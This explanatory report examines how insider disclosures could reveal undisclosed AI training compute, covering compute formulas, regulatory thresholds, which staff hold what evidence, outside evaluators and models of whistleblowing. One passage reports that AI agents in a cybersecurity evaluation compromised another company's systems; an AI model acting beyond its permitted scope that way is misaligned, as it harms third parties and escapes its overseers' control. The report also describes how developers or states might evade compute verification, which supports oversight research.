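# Insider disclosures as evidence of undisclosed AI training compute

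## What undisclosed training compute is and why outsiders struggle to see it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train an AI model. Developers have generally obtained more capable models by using more of it, so lawmakers in the European Union and California chose it as a trigger for regulation. It is also easy to keep secret, because regulators, rival states and journalists mostly don't know how many chips a developer ran or for how long.

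Insiders might close some of that gap. An insider here is anyone whose work gives them non-public knowledge of the compute, such as an engineer on the training team, a contractor who wired the building, or a supplier who shipped the chips. How much insiders can be relied on depends first on what they would have to reveal. "Undisclosed compute" means any training run or computing capacity that the responsible party has not reported, whether or not it had a duty to, so the term covers very different situations.

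### Two ways to count

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, with the slash, is a speed: the number of those operations a chip performs each second. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the two standard estimates. One starts from the model:

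training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that each token requires, about two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the European Commission calculates 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The approximation suits large dense language models, which use every parameter to process every token. It overstates the total for designs that use only some of their parameters at a time. It can also miss much of the compute used in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever scored well, because generating the attempts also takes compute.

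The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the run achieves. It is always well below 100%, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Take 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick for AI capacity, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) the sum is

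100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The first formula gives the same total for a dense model with one trillion parameters and about 52 trillion training tokens. So a person who knows only the chips and a person who knows only the model can check each other's accounts.

The 40% is an assumption. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples, which would raise the total to 3.9 × 10²⁶, and it accepts any method that a provider judges accurate to within 30%. An outsider who gets the chip count right but the duration wrong by a month will be off by about as much.

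A larger source of confusion is what belongs in the total. The Commission counts cumulatively when it assesses whether a model crosses the EU threshold. It includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even samples the developer later discards, but excludes evaluations, failed experiments and research whose only product is what the researchers learned. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, uses a narrower definition in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, counting only the final training run. It estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs behind released models. An employee who sees the whole research budget could therefore truthfully report roughly ten times the compute given in an accurate declaration.

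### The thresholds

Two laws set thresholds for these totals. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks, according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP.

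The 100,000-chip cluster in the example would pass the EU figure in about three days and the Californian one in about 29. Over the full 90 days, roughly 3,200 H100s would be enough to pass the EU figure, and 32,000 would be enough to pass the Californian one. Clusters of either size are no longer unusual. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Based on that year's trends, Epoch projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

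How precise an insider has to be also depends on how far the run is from a threshold. The run in the worked example exceeds the EU threshold about thirtyfold, so a source could overstate its compute by a factor of ten and still be right that it exceeds the threshold. It exceeds California's threshold only threefold. If the source said 100,000 chips when the true number was 30,000, the real total would be 9 × 10²⁵, which is below California's threshold.

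### Four cases, and which of them break a rule

Suppose the 100,000-chip run took place and nobody outside the company knew of it. The most dramatic explanation is that the company, or a state, secretly built a data centre. Hiding it would not in itself break either threshold rule, because both apply to models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), considers agreements that would require parties to declare their facilities. Hiding a data centre would violate such an agreement, and the paper would treat a large collection of chips scattered over many small sites in the same way.

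An undeclared run in a known data centre is probably harder to spot, because outsiders can see the building but not what its chips have been used for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. The run in the worked example would occupy about 6% of that capacity for three months, alongside customer traffic, experiments and the company's other work. Whether such a run breaks a rule depends on the resulting model and on whether the law required the developer to report it.

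A developer may also declare a training run but give a false figure, such as 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3 × 10²⁶. If the law required the declaration, a deliberate misstatement of that size breaks the law, but an honest estimate that turns out 20% low does not, because it falls within the Commission's margin. An apparent gap may also disappear once both sides apply the same counting rules.

The last possibility is compute that is merely unpublished. A developer can notify the Commission and meet every duty it has without telling the public anything, because the Commission keeps the business information it receives confidential. An employee who leaks the number in that case reveals a secret but no wrongdoing. News coverage can easily miss this distinction, because a large number that is new to the public tends to look like a concealed one.

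### How little developers publish

Developers of the leading models usually don't publish their training compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found training compute among the most opaque topics. Only IBM and Writer, neither of which is a leading developer, disclosed the compute used for their final training run. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the criteria also changed. The new criteria less easily explain reversals by individual companies. AI21 Labs, for example, published a training compute figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave none in 2025.

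*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied the index's criteria to 41 entries for "open-weight" models, whose parameters anyone can download. Only two entries met the criterion for compute used in the final run. Others gave chip-hours or a compute budget but too little about the method, or about which stage of training the number covered. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) nevertheless found a compute estimate for all 35 open-weight systems in its sample, because an estimate does not require the developer to disclose compute. Of Islam and Zaman's 41 entries, 37 met the criterion for data size, and anyone can count the parameters of a model they have downloaded, so outsiders can often estimate compute themselves as 6 × parameters × tokens.

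Closed models, which users can reach only through services run by the developer or its partners, rarely allow this. Costa found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed systems in his sample, and none for any closed system released in 2026. His paper is a single-author preprint and he did not attempt a census, but individual cases fit his findings. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, lists the model's parameter count, architecture and training data as undisclosed, which leaves outsiders without either input to the formula.

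OpenAI disclosed slightly more about GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September 2026, after both audits had closed their samples. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, has prices and dozens of benchmark scores but no figure for parameters, training tokens or FLOP. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company said it trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. That supplies only one of the four terms in the hardware formula, so it is compatible with very different totals. If 100,000 H100-class chips ran at 40% utilisation for 30 days, they would give about 10²⁶ FLOP. Chips two and a half times as fast, running for 180 days, would give 1.6 × 10²⁷.

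Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists tests of two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. Companies publish their total computing capacity even less often. Epoch describes OpenAI as the only frontier laboratory to have directly disclosed its capacity over time. OpenAI reported it as electrical power, which reached 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025. Outsiders can use that figure to estimate roughly how many chips the company can run, but not what share of them trained which model.

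### A claim that outsiders cannot check

Developers sometimes report compute they did not use. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed parts of its training after agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations compromised another company's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and added that its "largest planned frontier RL run remains on hold". *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that OpenAI had restarted that run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place.

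There is no particular reason to doubt this, but outsiders cannot check it. Neither post gives a chip count, a FLOP figure or a location for the run. It is also unclear whether the run had begun before the pause, since it was described as "planned" in August and "restarted" in September. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued throughout, so the company's data centres should have stayed active. Press reports such as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) repeated the company's account but did not corroborate it, which would require independent evidence. A handful of OpenAI's employees could presumably check the account against records of which jobs ran on which machines.

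### What it means to verify

Baker and colleagues define verification as checking that all parties follow agreed-on rules. An insider's disclosure can help with this in three ways, which require very different strengths of evidence.

An insider's disclosure can start an inquiry. If an engineer tells a regulator that 100,000 chips spent three months on a run missing from the company's declarations, the regulator has enough reason to ask for the records. The engineer may be wrong about the chip count or the purpose of the run, but a mistake at this stage does limited harm, at least where the regulator has the power to ask and can do so in private.

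To prove a violation, the verifier (the regulator, treaty body, state or outside investigator testing the declaration) has to establish how many chips ran and for how long, that the work counted as training under the applicable definition, that the total passed the threshold, and that the developer had a duty to report it and did not. Few sources will know all of this, since an engineer who worked on the cluster may never have seen the declaration, and the lawyer who filed it may have no first-hand knowledge of the cluster.

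Showing compliance is different because it means establishing that something did not happen anywhere. Baker and colleagues say this requires showing that the developer has described its declared uses of compute accurately, that the use of every known data centre is accounted for, and that there are no hidden data centres. They list whistleblower programmes among six possible layers of verification and rate them as relatively simple and ready to use, but of unclear effectiveness, since the result depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. In the case of the OpenAI pause, one employee with a job log dated 20 August could show that the big run was under way when the company said it was on hold, but no single employee could show that OpenAI had not started a comparable run under another name, on a cluster that employee had never heard of.

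## Which insiders know what about a training run

Most people who work on a developer's computing never open its job logs. A technician who replaces failed chips may know exactly how many chips the building holds but not what they are computing. Baker and colleagues' table lists the staff who would have information about each of three kinds of violation. These roughly match three of the cases of undisclosed compute: a false figure for a declared run, an undeclared run in a known data centre, and an undeclared data centre.

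| Staff named by Baker and colleagues | False figure for a declared run | Undeclared run, known data centre | Undeclared data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and engineers | yes | yes | yes |
| Executives, managers and officials who order or coordinate it | yes | yes | yes |
| Staff who defeat monitoring devices, if there are any | yes | yes | yes |
| Cluster managers | – | yes | – |
| Cluster designers and installers | – | – | yes |
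| Data-centre builders, maintenance and security staff | – | – | yes |
| Suppliers of chips, energy and equipment | – | – | yes |
| Finance, procurement and legal staff | – | – | yes |

Baker and colleagues set out to name only some of the employees who would know, so a group marked with a dash might still know. Cluster managers, for example, could surely spot a false chip count. The table has no column for unpublished compute, because not publishing it breaks no rule, but the same people would know about it. Each group's work determines what it would see.

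### From the training team to the boardroom

Training engineers come closest to knowing a run's total compute. They know the model's size, how much data it learns from and how many chips their job occupies, and they measure utilisation because idle chips waste money. So they can calculate the total with either formula. They generally don't know what the company has declared or what other teams have done. For example, an engineer on the first stage of training, in which the model learns from text, may not know how much compute another team later spent on reinforcement learning.

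Engineers who had no part in a hidden run can also have evidence of it. Baker and colleagues include among them engineers on a compliant project that the company has altered as cover. For example, if a company conceals a run by adding its chip-hours to those of a declared experiment, the engineers on that experiment would know that it never used that many chip-hours, even if they had never heard of the other run.

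Cluster managers operate the scheduling software that assigns jobs to machines, so they see how many chips each project held, and when. That makes them probably the best single source on an undeclared run in a known data centre. They are a weaker source on what a job was for, because a log might show that a job with a code name held 40,000 chips for six weeks without showing whether it trained a model, generated text for another model to learn from, or served customers. The log also records that the chips were assigned to the job, which is weak evidence of how heavily the job used them. A manager's logs cover only the clusters that the manager runs.

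Builders and technicians can count racks, read the model numbers on the hardware and say when the power came on. For a secret data centre, that may be enough for a verifier to start looking. These workers rarely know what the machines are for, and a contractor may not even know who the final customer is.

Suppliers are further still from the training run. A chip company knows what it shipped and to whom, but chips can pass through server makers and resellers, and a buyer can move them after delivery. A power company knows how much power a site drew and for how long. That figure includes cooling and networking equipment, which, as Baker and colleagues point out, an analyst must subtract before estimating what the chips did. It also doesn't distinguish 100,000 older chips from a smaller number of newer ones that do more work per watt. Supplier evidence is most useful when the data centre itself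 is hidden, because hiding one tends to require unusual suppliers. Baker and colleagues give the example of a data centre placed underwater to avoid satellites, whose owner might have to hire one of the few companies that have built one before.

Finance and procurement staff see purchase orders, leases and cloud bills from every site, including sites the engineers have never heard of. Cloud companies usually bill by the chip-hour, which provides half of what a compute estimate needs, but the bills don't show how the company divided those hours. On Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI, an accountant who treated the whole research bill as one training run could overstate that run's compute tenfold or more. Legal staff, whom Baker and colleagues put in the same administrative group, may be the only people below the executives who have read the declaration closely.

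Executives and officials know the purpose of a training run, and they may know both the true compute figure and the declared one. They are also the best witnesses to intent, which distinguishes a deliberate misstatement from a bad estimate. But they usually work from summaries rather than logs, and they have the most to lose if the violation is exposed. Baker and colleagues also include the lower-level managers and government staff who coordinate a violation, some of whom will have seen more of the detail.

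### How many people that is

Large AI projects involve hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues counted the names in the contributions sections of three models' papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies described 85 of the people named for GPT-4, 222 for Llama 3 and 712 for Gemini as core contributors.

These numbers undercount insiders because they leave out the people who build and maintain data centres, the staff of suppliers, and probably many of the developer's own employees, such as product teams. The GPT-4 figure also excludes Microsoft, whose Azure division OpenAI's paper thanks for designing and managing the infrastructure, so it misses many of the people who looked after GPT-4's machines. Baker and colleagues put two suppliers, the chip manufacturer TSMC and Amazon's cloud business, at around 100,000 employees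 each, which is far too many for a verifier to interview.

The number of people listed in a contributions section is probably higher than the number who know how much compute the training run used. Someone who cleaned data or wrote safety tests can be listed without ever learning how many chips were involved.

These figures are for older models, from 2023 and 2024, and the three companies defined "contributor" differently, so the rise from 287 to 1,254 is not a trend. Teams may also shrink. Baker and colleagues expect that AI systems could take over much of the engineering, leaving fewer people able to report a violation, though they think some leaders, data-centre builders and overseers would remain. If that is right, the people lost would mainly be the engineers who can work out a FLOP total. Technicians would still know the hardware and executives the purpose, but fewer people would know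 both.

### What one technician could establish

Take a technician at a site with 100,000 H100s. The technician knows the chip count and knows that the site drew about 130 megawatts for 90 days, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip once the servers and cooling are included. The constant load suggests that the chips were busy. If every chip had run at its peak rate throughout, they would have performed

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

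The technician does not know the utilisation, which might be anywhere from 25% to 50%. (Baker and colleagues say that developers already commonly reach about 50% in training.) Nor does the technician know how much of the site worked on the model in question. Say it was between 30% and 100%. The limits are then

lowest: 7.8 × 10²⁶ × 0.25 × 0.30 ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

highest: 7.8 × 10²⁶ × 0.50 × 1.00 ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

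On these assumptions, the technician's evidence proves that the run passed the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, because even the lowest figure is almost six times that. California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP lies inside the range, so the evidence does not prove that the run passed it.

One more fact from a colleague could settle whether the run passed California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. To pass it, utilisation multiplied by the run's share of the chips must be at least 0.13. If a cluster manager could say that the run held two-thirds of the chips, the total would be at least 1.3 × 10²⁶ even at 25% utilisation. If an engineer had instead measured utilisation at 45%, even a 30% share would give slightly more than 10²⁶.

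The weak point is the 30% floor. A site that runs models for customers all day also draws a lot of power, and nothing the technician can see rules that out. The threshold also applies to each model separately. If the site had divided the lowest total equally among six models, each would have been just under 10²⁵. The technician can therefore establish the scale of the computing, but someone else has to show that it was training and that it produced one model. The technician probably can't say whether the company declared the run either.

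### Compartmentation and scattered sites

The colleagues in that example may never meet because of compartmentation, which means dividing work so that each person knows only what their task requires. Companies do this for ordinary reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. A company with something to hide can go further by giving projects code names and separating the people who buy chips from the people who use them. Baker and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a violator involves only a small group of carefully vetted people and keeps them under surveillance.

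Their main countermeasure relies on employees being able to contradict a declaration without knowing of any violation. The verifier would ask employees to check the parts of the declaration that concern their own work. In one low-technology version, the developer loads its training code and compute allocation records onto a single computer. An employee reads the relevant entries while representatives of the developer and the verifier supervise from seats where they cannot see the screen. This keeps trade secrets from the verifier and makes it harder for the developer to intimidate the employee. A technician who had installed 50,000 chips in a hall and read that it contained 30,000 could report the mismatch without knowing what the other 20,000 were used for.

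This works only if the developer agrees to it, so it is more useful under a treaty or to a regulator with strong powers than to a journalist. It also doesn't help if everyone who checks the false entries is willing to lie. Baker and colleagues concede that enough compartmentation and loyalty might produce such a group.

Developers can divide the hardware as well as the staff. In distributed training, each site computes updates to the model from its share of the data, and the sites then combine their updates. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this to let many data centres work as a single one, and they mention groups of about 5,000 chips as small enough to make verification difficult. If the 100,000 chips in the example were spread over 20 such sites, a technician at one of them could establish only that the site had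 contributed between 3 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would not prove that the run had exceeded the EU threshold, although the same kind of evidence did prove it for a single large site.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a more extreme version. MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, has proposed a treaty that would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. An evader might therefore train on many clusters that each stay just below the limit. MIRI now proposes a limit on memory too, which it calculates would force the evader to use five times as many sites and nearly double the cost. It estimates that a secret run would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and concludes that nobody could guarantee that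 all the technicians would stay silent.

That may well be true, but a technician who visited one site would see a cluster that looked legal. Sixteen H100s running for 90 days at 50% utilisation perform about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. MIRI itself notes that an evader whose site was discovered could deny doing anything prohibited. The evader would have more to fear from a technician who serviced hundreds of identical sites, a buyer who paid for them, or an engineer who wrote the software that combined their results. Spreading a run across many sites increases the number of people who know something, but it may hardly increase the number who know that there is a run. This is one reason to be more cautious than Scher and Thiergart, who judge whistleblower programmes and staff interviews likely to be effective.

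### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit a new kind of insider, "embedded evaluators" from outside organisations who would work within the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said these researchers would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. If their access includes information about compute, the evaluators could be unusually good witnesses, since they would have an employee's view without depending on the company for a career.

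Anthropic has so far gone further, announcing on 15 October that it had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question.

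METR seems to have access to at least some information about compute. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as an example of material too commercially sensitive to publish, and says the company is giving evaluators deep access to its information instead. This describes a general approach and does not promise access to job logs or a chip inventory. If the exclusion of model architecture covers the number of parameters, METR could not estimate training compute from the model and would have to rely on hardware records.

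What METR learns may not reach the public either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Compute figures could easily fall under that description. METR did have the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

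OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They will examine whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and whether its safeguards and monitoring work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what they may see, which includes model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documentation. The list doesn't mention compute records. It isn't exhaustive, so an assessor might still see them, but none of the four has the job of checking how much compute OpenAI used.

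METR's task is to look for model misbehaviour, but it might also learn something about compute. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and METR may sample the run's checkpoints and monitoring records. If this is the run OpenAI said it had paused in August, and if those records are dated, they could help show whether the pause took place.

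Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which staff the assessors speak to, and that the company acknowledged METR's scope was narrower than METR had proposed. The engagements are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and thezvi puts Transluce's first assessment at six weeks. Such teams could miss a run that began after they left.

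The rules on talking to employees matter most for undisclosed compute, because a worried engineer might naturally think of approaching an assessor on site. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team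 has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so such an engineer could not tell them about an undeclared cluster without OpenAI learning of the contact.

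## How likely it is that someone speaks, and what silence shows

An engineer who knows about an undeclared cluster may never mention it to anyone. Whether a verifier hears of a hidden project depends on how many people know about it and how willing each of them is to speak. The simplest model supposes that n insiders each have the same probability p of disclosing the project in a given year, and that they decide independently. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

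chance of at least one disclosure in a year = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

OpenAI listed 287 people as contributors to GPT-4. If each of 287 insiders has a 0.1% chance of disclosing in a year, there is about a 25% chance that at least one of them does. If each has a 1% chance, it is about 94%. With only 50 insiders at 0.1%, it is about 5%. These figures are illustrations, because there is no good measurement of how likely an individual insider at an AI company is to disclose. With 287 insiders, almost everybody keeps quiet at either rate, but a disclosure is unlikely at 0.1% and very likely at 1%.

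### Why a large group can stay silent

The weak part of the model is its assumption that insiders decide independently. Colleagues share an employer, legal threats and often a belief about whether the project is justified, so whatever keeps one of them quiet may well keep the others quiet too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole group is loyal, meaning that no member would disclose the project under any circumstances. The chance of a disclosure then cannot exceed 50%, even with 10,000 insiders. For 287 people with a p of 1%, the chance of a disclosure falls from 94% to 47%, assuming the 1% applies only when the group is not loyal.

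This can happen even if the average willingness to speak stays the same. If each person on half of all possible teams has a 2% chance of disclosing, and nobody on the other half would ever disclose, the average is still 1%. But the chance that someone on a team of 287 discloses is now about 50%. Even with a correct average from a survey, an estimate would therefore greatly overstate how often hidden projects come to light.

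The number of people on the payroll can also be a poor guide to n. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and that the FBI checked the background of each. Most of them did not know what they were building. Some who did know passed secrets to the Soviet Union, while the American public learned of the atomic bomb only when the United States used it. An insider can therefore inform a rival state without informing anyone else, which matters if that state is the verifier.

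### What a silent year shows

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a verifier can infer from silence. Suppose the verifier starts with a 20% probability that a company has a hidden project known to 287 people, and a year passes without a disclosure. If p is 0.1%, a real project would produce a silent year 75% of the time. Assume for simplicity that a company with no hidden project would always produce one. The new probability is

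(0.2 × 0.75) ÷ (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.16

So the silent year lowers the probability that the project exists only from 20% to 16%. If p is 1%, a real project would produce a silent year less than 6% of the time, and the probability falls from 20% to about 1%.

| Insiders | Chance that each discloses in a year | At least one disclosure in 90 days | At least one disclosure in a year | Probability of a hidden project after a silent year (20% before) |
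|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 19% |
| 50 | 1% | 12% | 39% | 13% |
| 287 | 0.1% | 7% | 25% | 16% |
| 287 | 1% | 51% | 94% | 1% |

The table assumes independence, which means a longer silence can make up for a low p. Ten silent years at 0.1% are about as informative as one silent year at 1%. But if there is a 50% chance that no one in the group would ever speak, ten silent years at 0.1% lower the probability only to about 12%, and no length of silence can lower it below 11%.

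Even 50% may be too low for the projects that go ahead. A company that doubts its staff has a good reason not to start a hidden project, so the ones that do go ahead will tend to have loyal teams. A whistleblower programme could therefore deter many violations, and a year without tips could still be weak evidence that there were none.

Verifiers can also use methods that depend less on anyone's willingness to come forward. Besides anonymous reporting channels, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends interviews with researchers and the people close to them, and research into better lie detection for use on officials likely to know of covert projects. It also proposes sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for a secret project to catch researchers willing to join one. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping track of the hundreds to thousands of people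 with the skills to contribute to frontier AI or to design or make its chips, to confirm that none is working on a covert project. A loyal employee will not volunteer information but may still contradict a colleague in an interview, or disappear from public research without a good explanation.

### Estimating the leak rate from past conspiracies

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate p from history. He wanted to show that large scientific hoaxes would soon collapse, so he looked for real secrets that insiders had exposed and whose number of participants he could estimate. He used three American cases. Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme in 2013. In 1972, Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis.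 In 1998, Frederic Whitehurst revealed that some of the FBI's forensic methods were unsound. For each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, and calculated the lowest leak rate per person consistent with that.

| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
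| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

The highest of these rates is a quarter of the 0.1% used above. At that rate, 287 insiders would have about a 7% chance of producing a disclosure in a year, and a silent year would lower a 20% suspicion only to 19%. Grimes concludes that conspiracies of a thousand people or more soon become untenable, but his results imply that smaller ones can last much longer. At his lowest rate, a group of 313 people could go 40 years with less than a 5% chance of exposure. If that rate applied to AI companies, the staff of a project the size of the GPT-4 team would be very unlikely to expose it.

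There are good reasons not to rely on these rates, though. Grimes could use only conspiracies that someone had exposed, which probably makes leaks look more common than they are. He acknowledges this but thinks that counting whole workforces, instead of only the people who knew, more than makes up for it. His PRISM figure is the entire staff of the National Security Agency, and his Tuskegee figure is a modern estimate for the whole Public Health Service.

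That choice can change the estimate greatly. Grimes says that 28 agents were specifically involved in the FBI's hair analysis. If only those 28 had known, the rate would be about 0.44% a year, and the chance of a disclosure from 287 insiders within a year would be about 72% instead of 7%. The 72% figure is probably too high, since Whitehurst's complaints concerned the whole forensics department, but the smaller headcount is defensible. The bias from conspiracies that nobody exposed could be just as large, and there is no way to measure it.

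The formula has problems too. It limits the expected number of leaks to one a year however many people are involved, so no conspiracy can reach a 95% chance of exposure in less than three years. In the version that allows for conspirators dying of old age, the chance of exposure rises for decades and then falls, but the probability that a secret has come out by a given date can't fall over time. Neither problem matters much for a few hundred people over a few years. The more serious problem is that three cases with such uncertain headcounts can hardly distinguish a p that would make silence informative from one that would make it almost worthless as evidence.

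### Who speaks, and how long they take

Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997 before the scandal became public. The simple model would have counted a disclosure in the first year, although no outside verifier would have heard anything. Half the whistleblowers studied in Beri and Baker's *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026) also reported first to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. An engineer who complains only to a manager about an undeclared run has spoken up, but has told the verifier nothing and has warned the company.

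Beri and Baker drew their cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and about 80% of those were mid-level employees or executives.

At least 26 of the 30, or 87%, seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and the evidence was unclear in the other four cases. At least ten also had a grudge and eight had a financial motive. Few of them had any prospect of an official reward, so the sample provides little evidence about what rewards could achieve. Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case to try to allow for people's tendency to describe their own motives generously.

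Organisations retaliated against 57–67% of the whistleblowers, most often through harassment or unfair dismissal. (The range reflects cases with missing evidence.) At least four received death threats, and whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57%. All the whistleblowers spoke anyway, but fear of retaliation had weighed on at least 43%, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they said. Potential whistleblowers at an AI company would presumably have similar worries. Beri and Baker add that AI careers can be unusually lucrative and that the industry is tight-knit, so these people may have more to lose.

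The main limitation is that the sample includes only people who succeeded in bringing wrongdoing to light, not those who saw it and said nothing or whose reports led nowhere. So the study can show what motivates people who speak, but not how many people with the same motives stay silent, which we would need to know to estimate p. The cases are also famous, and 73% of them took place in the United States. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to anonymous cases being less likely to become famous.

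It is also unclear whether people would feel the same moral motive to report undisclosed compute as they do to report other wrongdoing. Most people recognise fraud or an unsafe workplace as wrong, but an engineer might see an undeclared training run as a paperwork issue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that states would agree to strict limits on AI only if concern about its risks were widespread, and that whistleblowers would then be likely. This argument is reasonable for the general population but weaker for researchers whom a state has chosen because they do not share that concern.

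Even insiders who are willing to speak take time to do so. At least 67% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but they may have discovered it long after it began. Among the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing lasted a median of three years, and in a quarter of them it lasted about eight years or more. These durations run until the wrongdoing stopped, so they don't directly measure how long insiders took to speak.

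A large training run can finish in 90 days. Even with 287 insiders and a p of 1%, the chance that someone discloses it in that time is only about 51%, and at 0.1% it is about 7%. A report that arrives a year later can still help prove that the run took place, but by then the developer has the model and may have released it. A verifier that wants to stop a run therefore needs a faster source. Insiders have longer to disclose a secret data centre, because people have to build it before anyone can train on it, and it may then operate for years.

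### Hidden projects that last for years

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, includes a model of such a project. The scenario presents its main proposal, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China would account for existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Each would worry that the other had kept some chips back.

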